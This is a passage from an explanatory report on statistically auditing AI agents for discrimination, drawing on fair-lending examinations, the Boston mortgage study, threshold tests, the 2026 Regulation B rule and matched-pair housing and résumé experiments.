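The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points around a rate of 50% requires about 1,570 recipients per group. A 10-point gap requires about 390, and a 2-point gap about 9,800.

With 100 recipients per group, an auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A recruiting agent that writes to 200 people could therefore have a serious bias that no test of its log would reliably detect.

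Several things raise the requirement:

- **Unequal groups.** If one group makes up only 10% of recipients, finding the 5-point gap takes about 8,700 records in total instead of 3,140.
- **Dependence.** If turns depend on each other as much as Gemma's did, the auditor needs about twice as many, or 3,300 per group.
- **A tolerance.** If the auditor accepts gaps of up to 2 points, a 5-point gap exceeds the limit by only 3, and showing that takes about 4,400 recipients per group.
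- **Restricting the test to deserving cases.** In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, comparing only people who truly belonged in the positive class took about 1.6 times as much data as comparing everyone.

### Testing many groups and actions

An auditor who compares five groups with a sixth on ten types of action runs 50 tests. Even if the agent is fair, two or three of those tests will probably have p-values below 0.05. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps.

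The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

p-value in position k ≤ 0.05 × k / number of tests

In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. The last result at or below its limit counts as significant, as do all those before it. Suppose there are ten tests, the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.05. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four results count as significant. With a Bonferroni correction two would count, and with no correction five would.

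The procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests. Tests of different action types depend on each other because someone who gets an invitation doesn't get a form notice. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows for any dependence but would accept only one of the ten results.

The choice of tests to include in a correction for multiple comparisons can matter as much as the correction method. Morla and colleagues planned to include every comparison, but noticed that some used overlapping data. They found four significant results after removing the overlap, compared with six under the original plan and three with Benjamini–Yekutieli. They reported all three numbers, but an auditor with a stake in the answer might report only one, so it is better to choose the tests before looking at the data.

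That list may need to go beyond legally protected groups. In another of Papachristou and Yuan's experiments, agents with randomly assigned traits sorted themselves by favourite colour about as strongly as by hobby.

### Monitoring an agent while it works

If an auditor runs an ordinary test on the log every week and steps in as soon as a gap appears, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks of the growing log, a fair agent has about a 19% chance of failing at least one, compared with 5% for a single check.

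Chugg and colleagues designed a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks. It works like a series of bets that the agent is unfair. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, and in each round takes one new recipient from each group. The money then changes as follows:

new total = old total × [1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)]

Y_A is 1 if the person from group A got the action and 0 otherwise, and Y_B is the same for group B. The auditor uses earlier results to set the stake, λ, between −0.5 and 0.5 before seeing the new pair. With a stake of 0.2, the total rises by 20% if only the person from A gets the action and falls by 20% if only the person from B does. If both or neither get it, the total stays the same.

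If the agent is fair, the bets neither make nor lose money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore stop and report a gap as soon as the total reaches $20.

Suppose an agent invites 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The best fixed stake, about 0.38, would bring the total to $20 after about 76 pairs on average. Real audits would take longer because the auditor has to learn what to stake. The number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to 1/gap², so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

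Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated permutation tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. The permutation tests produced far too many false alarms unless they were corrected for repeated checks, and the corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, which is useful for auditing agents because their underlying models change. To ignore gaps smaller than some tolerance, the auditor can split the money between two bets, one for each direction of the gap.

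The betting test allows later rounds to depend on earlier ones, as long as the two groups have equal chances in each round given everything that has happened so far. An agent with memory may violate this condition by accident, as in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. The test would detect a preference that began with early luck, and the alarm would be correct for that deployment.

Later work extends the approach to many data streams, such as one for each office or action type. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine the bets. With 20 streams, a Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only when one stream's total reaches $400. If all 20 totals are at $1.50, none is strong evidence alone, but multiplying them gives more than $3,000. Multiplication does badly if only one stream is unfair, because losses on the others can wipe out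 its gains, so the paper combines it with averaging. The analysis assumes that results within each stream are independent, which may not be true of an agent with a memory.

Auditors who buy monitoring software should check whether its error rate applies to each moment of a log separately or to all moments together. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes these two guarantees. Only the second is safe for someone who will act on the first alarm. Some monitors also use the scores behind an agent's decisions, which can contain more information than the decisions alone. But *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats score gaps only as a proxy for unequal decisions, since groups can have different scores and still get the same decisions.

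### Measuring separation in a network

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, small preferences may eventually divide them into separate camps. Researchers measure this with the assortativity coefficient:

R = (Σ M_kk − Σ a_k b_k) / (1 − Σ a_k b_k)

M_kk is the share of ties that connect two members of group k, and a_k and b_k are the shares of ties that start and end in that group. R is 1 if all ties connect members of the same group. If there are two equal groups and 60% of ties are within groups, R is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

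Random ties don't always give a coefficient (R) of zero. Lee counted a tie between two agents if their average trust in each other was at least 0.6. Each agent had nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other, so random ties would give an R of about −0.05. This is close to what Lee found for most models when labels were hidden. Gemma's R was 0.043 higher with visible labels than with hidden ones, but its value of −0.006 would look like no separation if compared with zero.

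The assortativity coefficient can also change differently from average trust. When Lee rationed cooperation, Falcon's assortativity rose from 0.083 to 0.105, while its trust gap fell slightly, from 0.046 to 0.043.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had four language models build networks one member at a time. Each newcomer saw 50 existing members, with their number of connections and one attribute such as gender, and chose three to connect with. Politics and religion divided the networks most, while age and gender had weaker effects. In ties between groups, one group also reached out more than the other. A single coefficient for the whole network doesn't show this imbalance, so an auditor should count the ties in each direction separately.

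Assortativity doesn't show why a network divided. Without information about attributes, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's models mostly chose the members with the most connections, so a group that gained more connections early could keep its lead even if no model preferred that group. A conditional logit model with a term for popularity can separate group preference from the effect of popularity, provided the log contains the options each newcomer had.

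### Why reading transcripts one at a time doesn't work

A company may ask a person or another language model to read an agent's transcripts and flag discrimination. This can catch an insult or an openly biased instruction, but a transcript with one recipient doesn't show how the agent would have treated someone from another group.

Gemma's figures show how little a single interaction can reveal. Suppose a reviewer thinks an agent is equally likely to be fair or to have Gemma's bias. Either kind would give neutral responses 30% of the time overall, but the biased agent would give them to the other group 35.3% of the time. Seeing one neutral response to a member of that group should raise the reviewer's probability of bias from 50% to only 54%, and seeing a compliment instead should lower it to 48%. A more perceptive reviewer would do no better, because the missing information is in other transcripts.

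Transcripts are more useful when the agent writes down a group preference, as Gharat and colleagues' recruiting agent often did in its search instructions. Reviewers can also supply data for the statistical tests. For example, a language model could rate the warmth of every message on a five-point scale, and the auditor could compare the average ratings across groups. The auditor should first remove names and other signs of group membership from the messages, or the reviewer's own bias could affect the ratings.

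### When no single agent shows the gap

Testing each agent separately can miss a gap in the system as a whole. Suppose one recruiting agent invites 80% of the people it handles and another invites 40%, and neither takes group into account. If a routing program sends 90% of group A to the first agent and 90% of group B to the second, the system invites 76% of group A and 44% of group B. Tests on each agent's own log would find no gap. A CMH test that used the agents as its bands would also find none, so the auditor has to compare rates for the whole system before adjusting for which agent handled each person.

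Small gaps can also build up along a chain of agents. If five agents screen candidates in turn, and each passes 90% of group A and 85% of group B, the ratio of pass rates at every step is 0.94, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But only 44% of group B gets through all five steps, compared with 59% of group A, so the overall ratio is 0.75, below the threshold.

In other cases, each agent's gap is too small to detect alone. If an agent contacts 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, and invites 52.5% of A and 47.5% of B on average, its expected z is only 0.7. Pooling the logs of 50 such agents raises the expected z to 5, assuming the logs are independent. Companies often run many copies of the same agent, so auditors may well have enough data to do this.

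Morla and colleagues cite a simulation by Madigan and colleagues, who reported bias in credit scoring by several agents but could not attribute it to any one agent.

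## What do fair-lending examinations catch and miss?

For decades, US bank regulators have searched lenders' records for discrimination. They compare individual loan files, run regressions on thousands of loans and map where each lender looks for customers. File comparisons and regressions cover only people who applied, so a lender could do well on both even if it never approached a whole group. Reviews of marketing can reveal this omission, but they give weaker evidence of its cause.

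### Comparing loan files

The main manual is the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which five federal regulators issued jointly. In the FDIC's version, an examiner draws two samples from the past year: denied applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a comparison group. The examiner then keeps only the "marginal" applicants, who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because regulators have found that discrimination is more likely among them.

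For each reason for denial, the examiner's benchmark is the denied applicant who came closest to qualifying. If the lender approved someone in the comparison group who was no better qualified than the benchmark, the lender has to explain why.

Suppose a lender denied three people in group B for having too much debt, with monthly payments at 41%, 43% and 46% of their incomes. It approved four people in group A with ratios of 38%, 40%, 42% and 44%. The benchmark is the denied applicant at 41%, so the lender has to explain why it approved the applicants at 42% and 44%.

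Examiners also look for unequal help. In an example from the procedures, a lender lowers one applicant's debt ratio to 42% by counting his short-term overtime pay. It denies a protected-group applicant whose ratio is 46% but would have been 41% with his overtime counted too. The examiner should use the 41%, even though the lender never calculated it.

File comparison suits agents that help people through a process, such as one that handles benefit claims and reminds some claimants about missing documents. The log can contain every reminder, and a program can search all the cases for overlaps, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. The method works less well for a recruiting agent, which may pass over 1,800 people without giving a reason that the auditor could use to rank them.

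When a lender doesn't record race, examiners may use a Hispanic surname as a proxy, assuming that the lender took the applicant to be Hispanic unless the lender can show otherwise. This tests for bias by perceived group. The assumption is at least as reasonable for a language model that reads every name.

Under the procedures, examiners also should not clear a lender just because the file contains a legitimate reason for a denial. The lender must have relied on that reason at the time. With an agent, neither a weak point in someone's profile nor the agent's own written explanation is enough to show what the agent relied on.

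### The Boston mortgage study

In a lending regression, the analyst estimates how much an applicant's group affects the decision after adjusting for credit factors. The simplest version is:

denied = a + b × group + c₁ × credit score + c₂ × debt ratio + … + error

"Denied" is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, and "group" is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. If b is 0.05, the lender denied people in group B 5 percentage points more often than people in group A with the same credit factors. To test pricing, the analyst replaces "denied" with the interest rate or fees.

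The best-known study of this kind, *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), used data from 1990, when Boston lenders were 2.7 times as likely to deny Black and Hispanic applicants as white ones. Lenders said the public data left out credit histories and other factors that explained the difference. The researchers asked them for the missing information on every Black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional mortgage and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants.

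The lenders were partly right, because Black and Hispanic applicants had weaker credit histories and more debt on average. Adjusting for these and other factors reduced the denial ratio from 2.7 to about 1.6. Lenders denied 11% of white applicants, and the researchers estimated that lenders would have denied 17% of Black and Hispanic applicants with the same characteristics. In the final version, published in the *American Economic Review*, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) also concluded that race played an important role, though a much smaller one than the raw figures suggested.

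A later summary by the Boston Fed (2020), the regional central bank where the researchers worked, gives figures that look different. Lenders denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and would have denied 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics, so the adjustment cut the gap from 18 percentage points to just over 8. The adjusted gap is probably larger here because it is based on the characteristics of minority applicants, who had weaker finances on average, so more of them were in the range where lenders used their judgement.

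Lenders had plenty of room for judgement because more than 80% of borrowers had flaws in their applications. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished applications. The gap in approval rates between white and minority applicants arose among flawed applications, where lenders seemed more willing to overlook a white applicant's flaws.

Examiners who read individual files could miss discrimination because almost every denied applicant had some flaw, which made almost every denial look legitimate. Denied minority applicants even had worse median qualifications than denied white applicants. Lenders could still have been biased, because a group with more weak applicants can have weaker denied applicants on average even if the lender also wrongly turned down some stronger ones. Munnell and colleagues concluded that the bias became apparent only when they combined many lenders'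 applications, and that examiners using the methods of the time would find only "the most flagrant abuses".

Critics argued that the study omitted important factors, used the wrong statistical model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne, one of the researchers, replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after the analysis took account of the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

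### A larger study with fuller data

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. By then, most lenders ran applications through automated underwriting software from the government-backed mortgage programmes. The software, which can't use race or neighbourhood, recommends whether to approve a loan, but the lender makes the final decision.

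The table shows how much more often lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in percentage points.

| Adjusted for | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, income, loan size, lender, county and other factors | 2 | 1 |

Most of the gap came from differences in credit factors. For example, Black applicants' average credit score was about 40 points lower than white applicants'. Unexplained gaps in price were also small. On a $200,000 loan, Black borrowers paid about $1 more a month in interest and about $40 more in upfront fees than similar white borrowers. Hispanic borrowers paid about $2 more a month in interest and about $80 more in upfront fees.

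The remaining gaps in denials are much smaller than the 8 points in the Boston study. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lenders' better compliance with the law, since both studies adjusted for detailed credit information. They also caution that mortgage lending is regulated more closely than most areas and that discrimination could increase if enforcement weakened, so their result isn't a good guide to how AI agents behave where nobody checks.

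### Factors missing from the data

If the analyst lacks a factor that affected decisions, the regression can blame group membership for its effect:

estimated gap = real gap + effect of the missing factor × difference between the groups in that factor

Suppose having no savings raises an applicant's chance of denial by 20 percentage points, and that among people with the same credit score and debts, 30% of group B have no savings, compared with 20% of group A. A regression that controls for credit score and debts but not savings would show group B being denied more often by 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percentage points, even if the lender ignored group membership. That is as large as the unexplained gap for Black applicants in the 2018–2019 data.

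Bhutta and colleagues used the underwriting software's recommendations to look for factors missing from their data. The software recommended denial 1.5 percentage points more often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same characteristics in the data. Since the software can't take race into account, the gap was probably due to something the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. The gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

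They also compared the 100 largest lenders. For each minority group they examined, at least 85 lenders had an unexplained gap in denials, but the gaps were larger at lenders that were stricter with white applicants. The least strict lenders had almost none. This pattern would be expected if strict lenders required more savings from everyone and minority applicants had less saved. The researchers concluded that missing factors explain at least some of the remaining gap. The evidence doesn't rule out bias, since strict lenders could also have been more biased.

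A log of everything the agent read about each person largely solves the problem of missing factors, but the auditor still has to turn that text into numbers. Two thousand profiles may contain thousands of details that could have affected the agent, and its 200 choices are too few to estimate the effect of each. The auditor could remove names and obvious signs of group membership, then have another language model rate every profile for experience and other relevant qualities. But if those ratings leave out something the agent used, the analysis will still be missing a factor.

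### Factors that carry the bias

An auditor can also adjust for too many factors. Adjusting for a factor that results from unequal treatment, or that mainly stands in for group membership, can hide discrimination. Statisticians call this included-variable bias.

Suppose an agent screens loan applications from two groups, A and B, each with 100 people, all with equally good finances. In each group, 40 people forget to attach a document. The agent asks 30 of them for it in group A but only 10 in group B, and everyone it asks sends it. The agent then recommends every complete application.

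| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete when submitted | 60 | 60 |
| Completed after a reminder | 30 | 10 |
| Recommended | 90 | 70 |
| Incomplete and not recommended | 10 | 30 |

The gap is 20 percentage points, but a regression that adjusts for whether the application was complete would find no gap. The agent discriminated in its reminders, but it recommended every complete application and no incomplete one, whatever the applicant's group.

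Bhutta and colleagues found that when credit factors couldn't account for a denial, lenders often said that the application was incomplete or that they couldn't verify something. The researchers acknowledge that lenders may have given minority applicants less help with their paperwork. They tested one version of this by comparing the incomes that home buyers reported in a survey with those in lenders' records, and found no clear sign that lenders understated minority buyers' incomes more often. They did find evidence that minority borrowers received worse service, measured for example by whether the lender closed the loan on time.

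Stand-ins for group membership cause a similar problem. For example, a recruiting agent might prefer people who played in a men's football league. Because the league is one of the factors the agent saw, adjusting for it would hide a preference for men.

Which factors to adjust for therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. To find out whether the agent reacted to group membership itself, the auditor should adjust for everything else the agent saw, except obvious signs of group such as the men's league. To find out whether a neutral-looking practice has an unjustified effect, the auditor should adjust only for factors that matter to the task. Running both regressions is useful because, if a gap appears only in the second, the auditor can add the other factors one at a time to see which accounts for it.

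In 2018, Jung and colleagues proposed risk-adjusted regression, a way to choose what to adjust for. The analyst first uses all the recorded factors to predict how likely each person is to succeed, for example to repay a loan. The regression then adjusts only for that prediction. A degree from a famous university would count only as far as it helped predict success. The method needs data on what happened to people after they were selected, and those data may reflect unequal treatment.

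### People who never applied

The Boston study deliberately looked only at people who had applied for mortgages. In 1989, other researchers at the same bank had found 24% fewer mortgages in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones, relative to the number of owner-occupied homes and after adjusting for income, wealth and other factors. But they couldn't tell whether the cause was lenders, estate agents, sellers or a lack of demand. Studying applicants isolated the lender's decision but left out anyone the lender had discouraged from applying or never approached.

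Some applicants also drop out of the data. Bhutta and colleagues excluded applications that people withdrew or didn't finish, since the lender had made no decision on them. They used a separate database to test whether lenders discouraged minorities from applying, and found no clear evidence that they did.

Examiners look for people whom a lender passed over by reviewing redlining, the practice of avoiding areas because of who lives there. Under the procedures that the FDIC published, they take six steps:

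1. Find the areas with a distinct minority population in the market that the lender could reasonably be expected to serve.
2. Check whether the lender excludes, underserves or avoids advertising in any of them.
3. Find mostly non-minority areas that the lender treats better.
4. Look for minority areas just outside the lender's chosen boundaries.
5. Ask the lender to explain the differences, and check whether its explanation holds for both kinds of area.
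6. Look for other evidence, such as loan files, interviews with local brokers and the lender's marketing.

Examiners also estimate the demand for credit in each minority area, and drop the analysis where demand is low. If competitors are active in an area that a lender avoids, this suggests the lender avoids it intentionally. Suppose 5% of a lender's applications come from minority areas, compared with 20% for similar lenders in the same city. The lender would have to explain why its share is a quarter of theirs. But the comparison isn't enough to prove redlining, and a lender can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors avoid the area too.

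That caution matters even more for AI agents. If most recruiting firms in a city use agents built on the same language model, those agents could all overlook the same people, and each firm would look normal compared with its peers.

In a marketing review, examiners ask how the lender chose who received pre-approved offers, how it compiled its telemarketing lists and which brokers it contacted. One warning sign is a list that leaves out postcodes with many minority residents. Another is a group making up a far smaller share of applicants than of the local population.

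Of the fair-lending methods, this method comes closest to examining how an agent chooses its recipients. The agent's search terms, filters and contact lists correspond to a lender's marketing criteria, and a good log contains all of them. The auditor needs to look beyond geography, because an agent can avoid a group by choosing certain job titles or websites as easily as by choosing certain neighbourhoods. As with lenders, the main weakness is that the comparison requires an outside estimate of whom the agent could have reached.

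### Judging choices by their results

The economist Gary Becker suggested that a prejudiced lender would demand more of minority applicants, so the ones it approved would be better borrowers. An outcome test looks for this by comparing how well selections turn out in each group. The auditor doesn't need to know which factors went into the decision, so the test seems to avoid both the missing-factor problem and the danger of adjusting for too much. Critics of the Boston study used similar reasoning when they brought up foreclosures.

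Average results can differ even when the decision-maker uses the same standard for everyone. Suppose a debt-collection agent phones anyone who has at least a 10% chance of replying. In both groups, some people have a 5% chance, but the rest have a 75% chance in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The agent phones only the people above the 10% threshold, so the reply rates among those it phones are 75% in A and 50% in B.

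The agent used the same 10% bar for both groups, but an outcome test would treat B's lower reply rate as evidence that the agent phones people in B on weaker grounds, and so harasses them more readily. If the agent were sending job invitations instead, the same numbers would wrongly suggest a bias against A, because people in A would seem to need a better chance of replying to be invited.

The test can also miss real bias. Suppose half of group A have a 20% chance of replying to an invitation and half have a 60% chance, while group B is split evenly between 20% and 40%. The agent invites everyone in A, but only the people in B with a 40% chance. Invitees in both groups reply 40% of the time, so the outcome test finds no bias, even though the agent invited people with a 20% chance only if they were in A.

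The relevant comparison is between people in the two groups who are just above the selection threshold. Each group's average also includes people far above it, whom even a biased agent would have selected. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

Outcome tests have other limits. Bhutta and colleagues point out that a mortgage default may cost the lender little because government programmes guarantee most of the risk. They also note that the test is meant to detect prejudice, not every decision based on race. Suppose an agent correctly learned that people in group B reply less often and used their names to skip some of them. It could satisfy the test by applying the same 10% bar to everyone, while still treating people differently because of their group.

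An agent can also affect the outcome the auditor measures. If it writes warm messages to group A and form letters to group B, more people in A will probably reply. The auditor may then conclude that the people the agent chose from A were better prospects.

### Estimating the bar itself

Threshold tests are meant to solve the problem of averages by directly estimating the threshold applied to each group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel introduced the best-known version in 2017 and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results in practice.

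The test combines the share of each group that was selected with the share of those selections that succeeded. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the chances of replying in a group are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, m, and the agent contacts everyone above a bar, t. Then:

selection rate, s = (m − t) / m

reply rate, r = (m + t) / 2

Solving these two equations for the bar gives:

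t = 2r(1 − s) / (2 − s)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 75% | 50% |
| Reply rate among people contacted | 50% | 30% |
| Estimated bar | 20% | 20% |

The selection ratio here is 0.67, which suggests the agent is biased against group B, but the reply rates suggest it favours B. The threshold calculation shows that it may have applied the same cutoff to both groups, because chances range from zero to 80% in group A but only from zero to 40% in group B.

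That answer depends on the assumed shape. If half of group B had a 10% chance of replying and the other half a 30% chance, a 50% selection rate and a 30% reply rate would fit any bar from just above 10% to 30%, so the agent could be treating group B better than A, worse or the same. The published test fits more flexible curves to data from many police departments at once, but it still relies on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

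Threshold tests also need the selection rate, so they work only if the agent's log includes the candidate pool. If the agent scores every candidate, an auditor with access to it may have a better option, which is to compare the lowest score accepted in each group and then check whether people with similar scores near the cutoff reply equally often across groups. The second step is needed because the agent might give people in one group lower scores than they deserve.

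The auditor could also ask the company to contact a random sample of the people the agent passed over, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. Sending a hundred extra job invitations would be a small burden, but reporting a hundred random customers for fraud would be harder to justify.

### The 2026 rule on credit discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex, religion, age and some other characteristics. It covers all kinds of credit, including credit cards, car loans and business loans. Regulation B, which implements the act, allowed disparate-impact claims for almost 50 years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that provision in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which it published in April and which took effect on 21 July.

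Under the new rule, a neutral-looking practice breaks the Act only if someone uses a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. In the earlier night-shift example, the agent's preference for people who log in during office hours would be lawful under this Act unless someone had designed or used it to exclude a group.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images, so a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise can't count as discouragement. A statement breaks the rule if the lender knows, or should know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Encouraging messages aimed at one group don't count as discouraging people who weren't the intended recipients.

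The CFPB defines an intended recipient as anyone the lender could reasonably expect to receive the message. That means the people a letter is addressed to, or the general public for a sign in a window.

If a lender's agent sent most of its friendly credit offers to group A, the people it left out in group B couldn't claim that those offers had discouraged them.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law contains no such phrase. The agency says its predecessor, the Federal Reserve Board, relied only on congressional reports when it adopted the effects test in 1977. It also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to take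 race into account, which could be unconstitutional.

The agency reasoned that an encouraging message is unlikely to discourage people who never received it and may not know it exists. It said the old rule had restricted lenders' speech and ordinary business decisions. But it conceded that lenders may leave some groups out of advertising campaigns, and that some people may not learn about all the credit available to them.

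The agency received roughly 64,500 comments, mostly from individuals, and a majority opposed the proposal. Critics pointed out that the congressional reports mentioned the *Griggs* employment case, and that one federal appeals court had held that the credit law allowed such claims. They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. Several said that targeted digital advertising excludes people by keeping them unaware of an offer, and one warned that the rule would protect lenders who left a group out on purpose.

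The CFPB answered that redlining is still illegal because a lender can't deny applications or offer worse terms based on a protected characteristic. That rule does little to help someone who never received an offer and so never applied. Home loans have more protection than other credit because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims and some states have similar laws.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use methods such as BISG to estimate their customers' race and check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left it to the courts to decide whether statistics alone can prove disparate treatment, so a regression on an agent's log could still be useful evidence that the agent reacted to group membership.

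### Lawsuits and New Jersey's rule

On 29 October 2026, the civil rights organisation National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents the plaintiffs, the old rule had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* (Law360) described the case as the second against the new rule.

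New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers areas including home lending, housing and employment. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that state officials have said the rule's provisions on automated decision-making apply to lending.

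According to the association, someone challenging a lender under the rule can use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that the gap is large or statistically significant. In housing and home lending, the business would also have to prove that it had no less discriminatory way to achieve its aim. The association argues that lenders could protect themselves only by considering race, which federal law forbids, and that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported in early September.

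If the association has described it correctly, the rule could protect people whom a lender's agent never contacted, while the federal rule on discouragement would cover only the people the lender meant to address. A claimant could compare the people the agent contacted with the state's population. But census figures include many people who don't want a loan or couldn't repay one, which might explain a gap between the two groups. To show that it did, the lender would need its own record of whom the agent considered.

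## What do matched-pair experiments on people catch and miss?

In a matched-pair experiment, researchers present an employer or landlord with two applicants who are alike in everything relevant except a signal of group membership, and compare the responses. Because the researchers create the applicants, they avoid a problem with regressions on a lender's files, which can leave out something the lender saw. These experiments have produced some of the best evidence of discrimination by people and companies. But the applicant always makes contact first, so the results don't show whom the employer or landlord would have approached unprompted.

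### Two people ask about the same home

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has paid for national matched-pair studies about once a decade since the late 1970s. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports the fourth. For each test, the researchers picked a recently advertised home at random. Two trained testers of the same sex and similar age, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, separately asked about it. Both claimed finances that clearly qualified them. Each tried to get an appointment, asked which homes were available, asked to see them, and wrote down what happened.

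The researchers ran 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for sales. Minority testers could usually get an appointment if their white partners could. The largest gap at this stage was for Black buyers, whom agents refused to meet 2.4 percentage points more often than their white partners. The differences were clearer later, in how many homes the agents mentioned and showed.

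| Compared with white testers | Homes the agent mentioned | Homes the agent showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

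In one test, a housing agent showed a white man a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment. A Hispanic tester who came to the same office two hours later was told that nothing was available. Most testers could not have noticed such a difference alone. An auditor who counted appointments would have found almost equal treatment. Counting contacts would likewise miss the difference in how the invented AI agent treats two groups when it contacts them equally but sends one of them more form notices.

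Some differences in how the two testers are treated are due to chance. For example, a landlord may rent out an apartment between the two visits. The researchers therefore rely mainly on a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports that the share of tests in which agents told the white renter about more homes was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which they told the Black renter about more.

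The subtraction also removes any real favouritism towards minority testers, so a small net gap doesn't show that every agent was fair. When agents showed a white buyer whiter neighbourhoods than a Black or Asian partner, the difference averaged about 17 percentage points. When they did the reverse, it averaged 14 to 15 points. Across all tests, the net difference was less than 2 points. The differences in each direction could be due to chance, or agents could have been steering buyers both ways.

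The researchers also checked whether agents were likely to recognise a tester's race. Three people judged each tester's race from a name and a speech recording, and another three also saw a photograph. Black and Asian renters whose race was easy to identify from name and speech had significantly more trouble getting an appointment than those who came across as white. The nearly equal appointment rates therefore include some callers whose race the agent may not have recognised.

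In-person tests have weaknesses that training can't fully remove. HUD notes that researchers can't randomly assign race to a tester and that testers usually know the study's purpose, which may affect how they behave. Testers also can't legally put false information in a rental or loan application, so the tests stop before the final decision. Turner and colleagues think their results probably understate discrimination, partly because every tester was clearly qualified. The Boston mortgage study likewise found little difference among applicants with flawless records.

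### Résumés instead of people

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications and compare the replies. They can send the same résumé under a white-sounding name one day and a Black-sounding name the next, so a tester's manner can't affect the result.

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés. One résumé of each kind had a Black-sounding name, and the other had a white-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience.

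The researchers would have learned very little from a single advertisement. For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the white-sounding names for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined results from hundreds of employers, so they couldn't say which ones discriminated.

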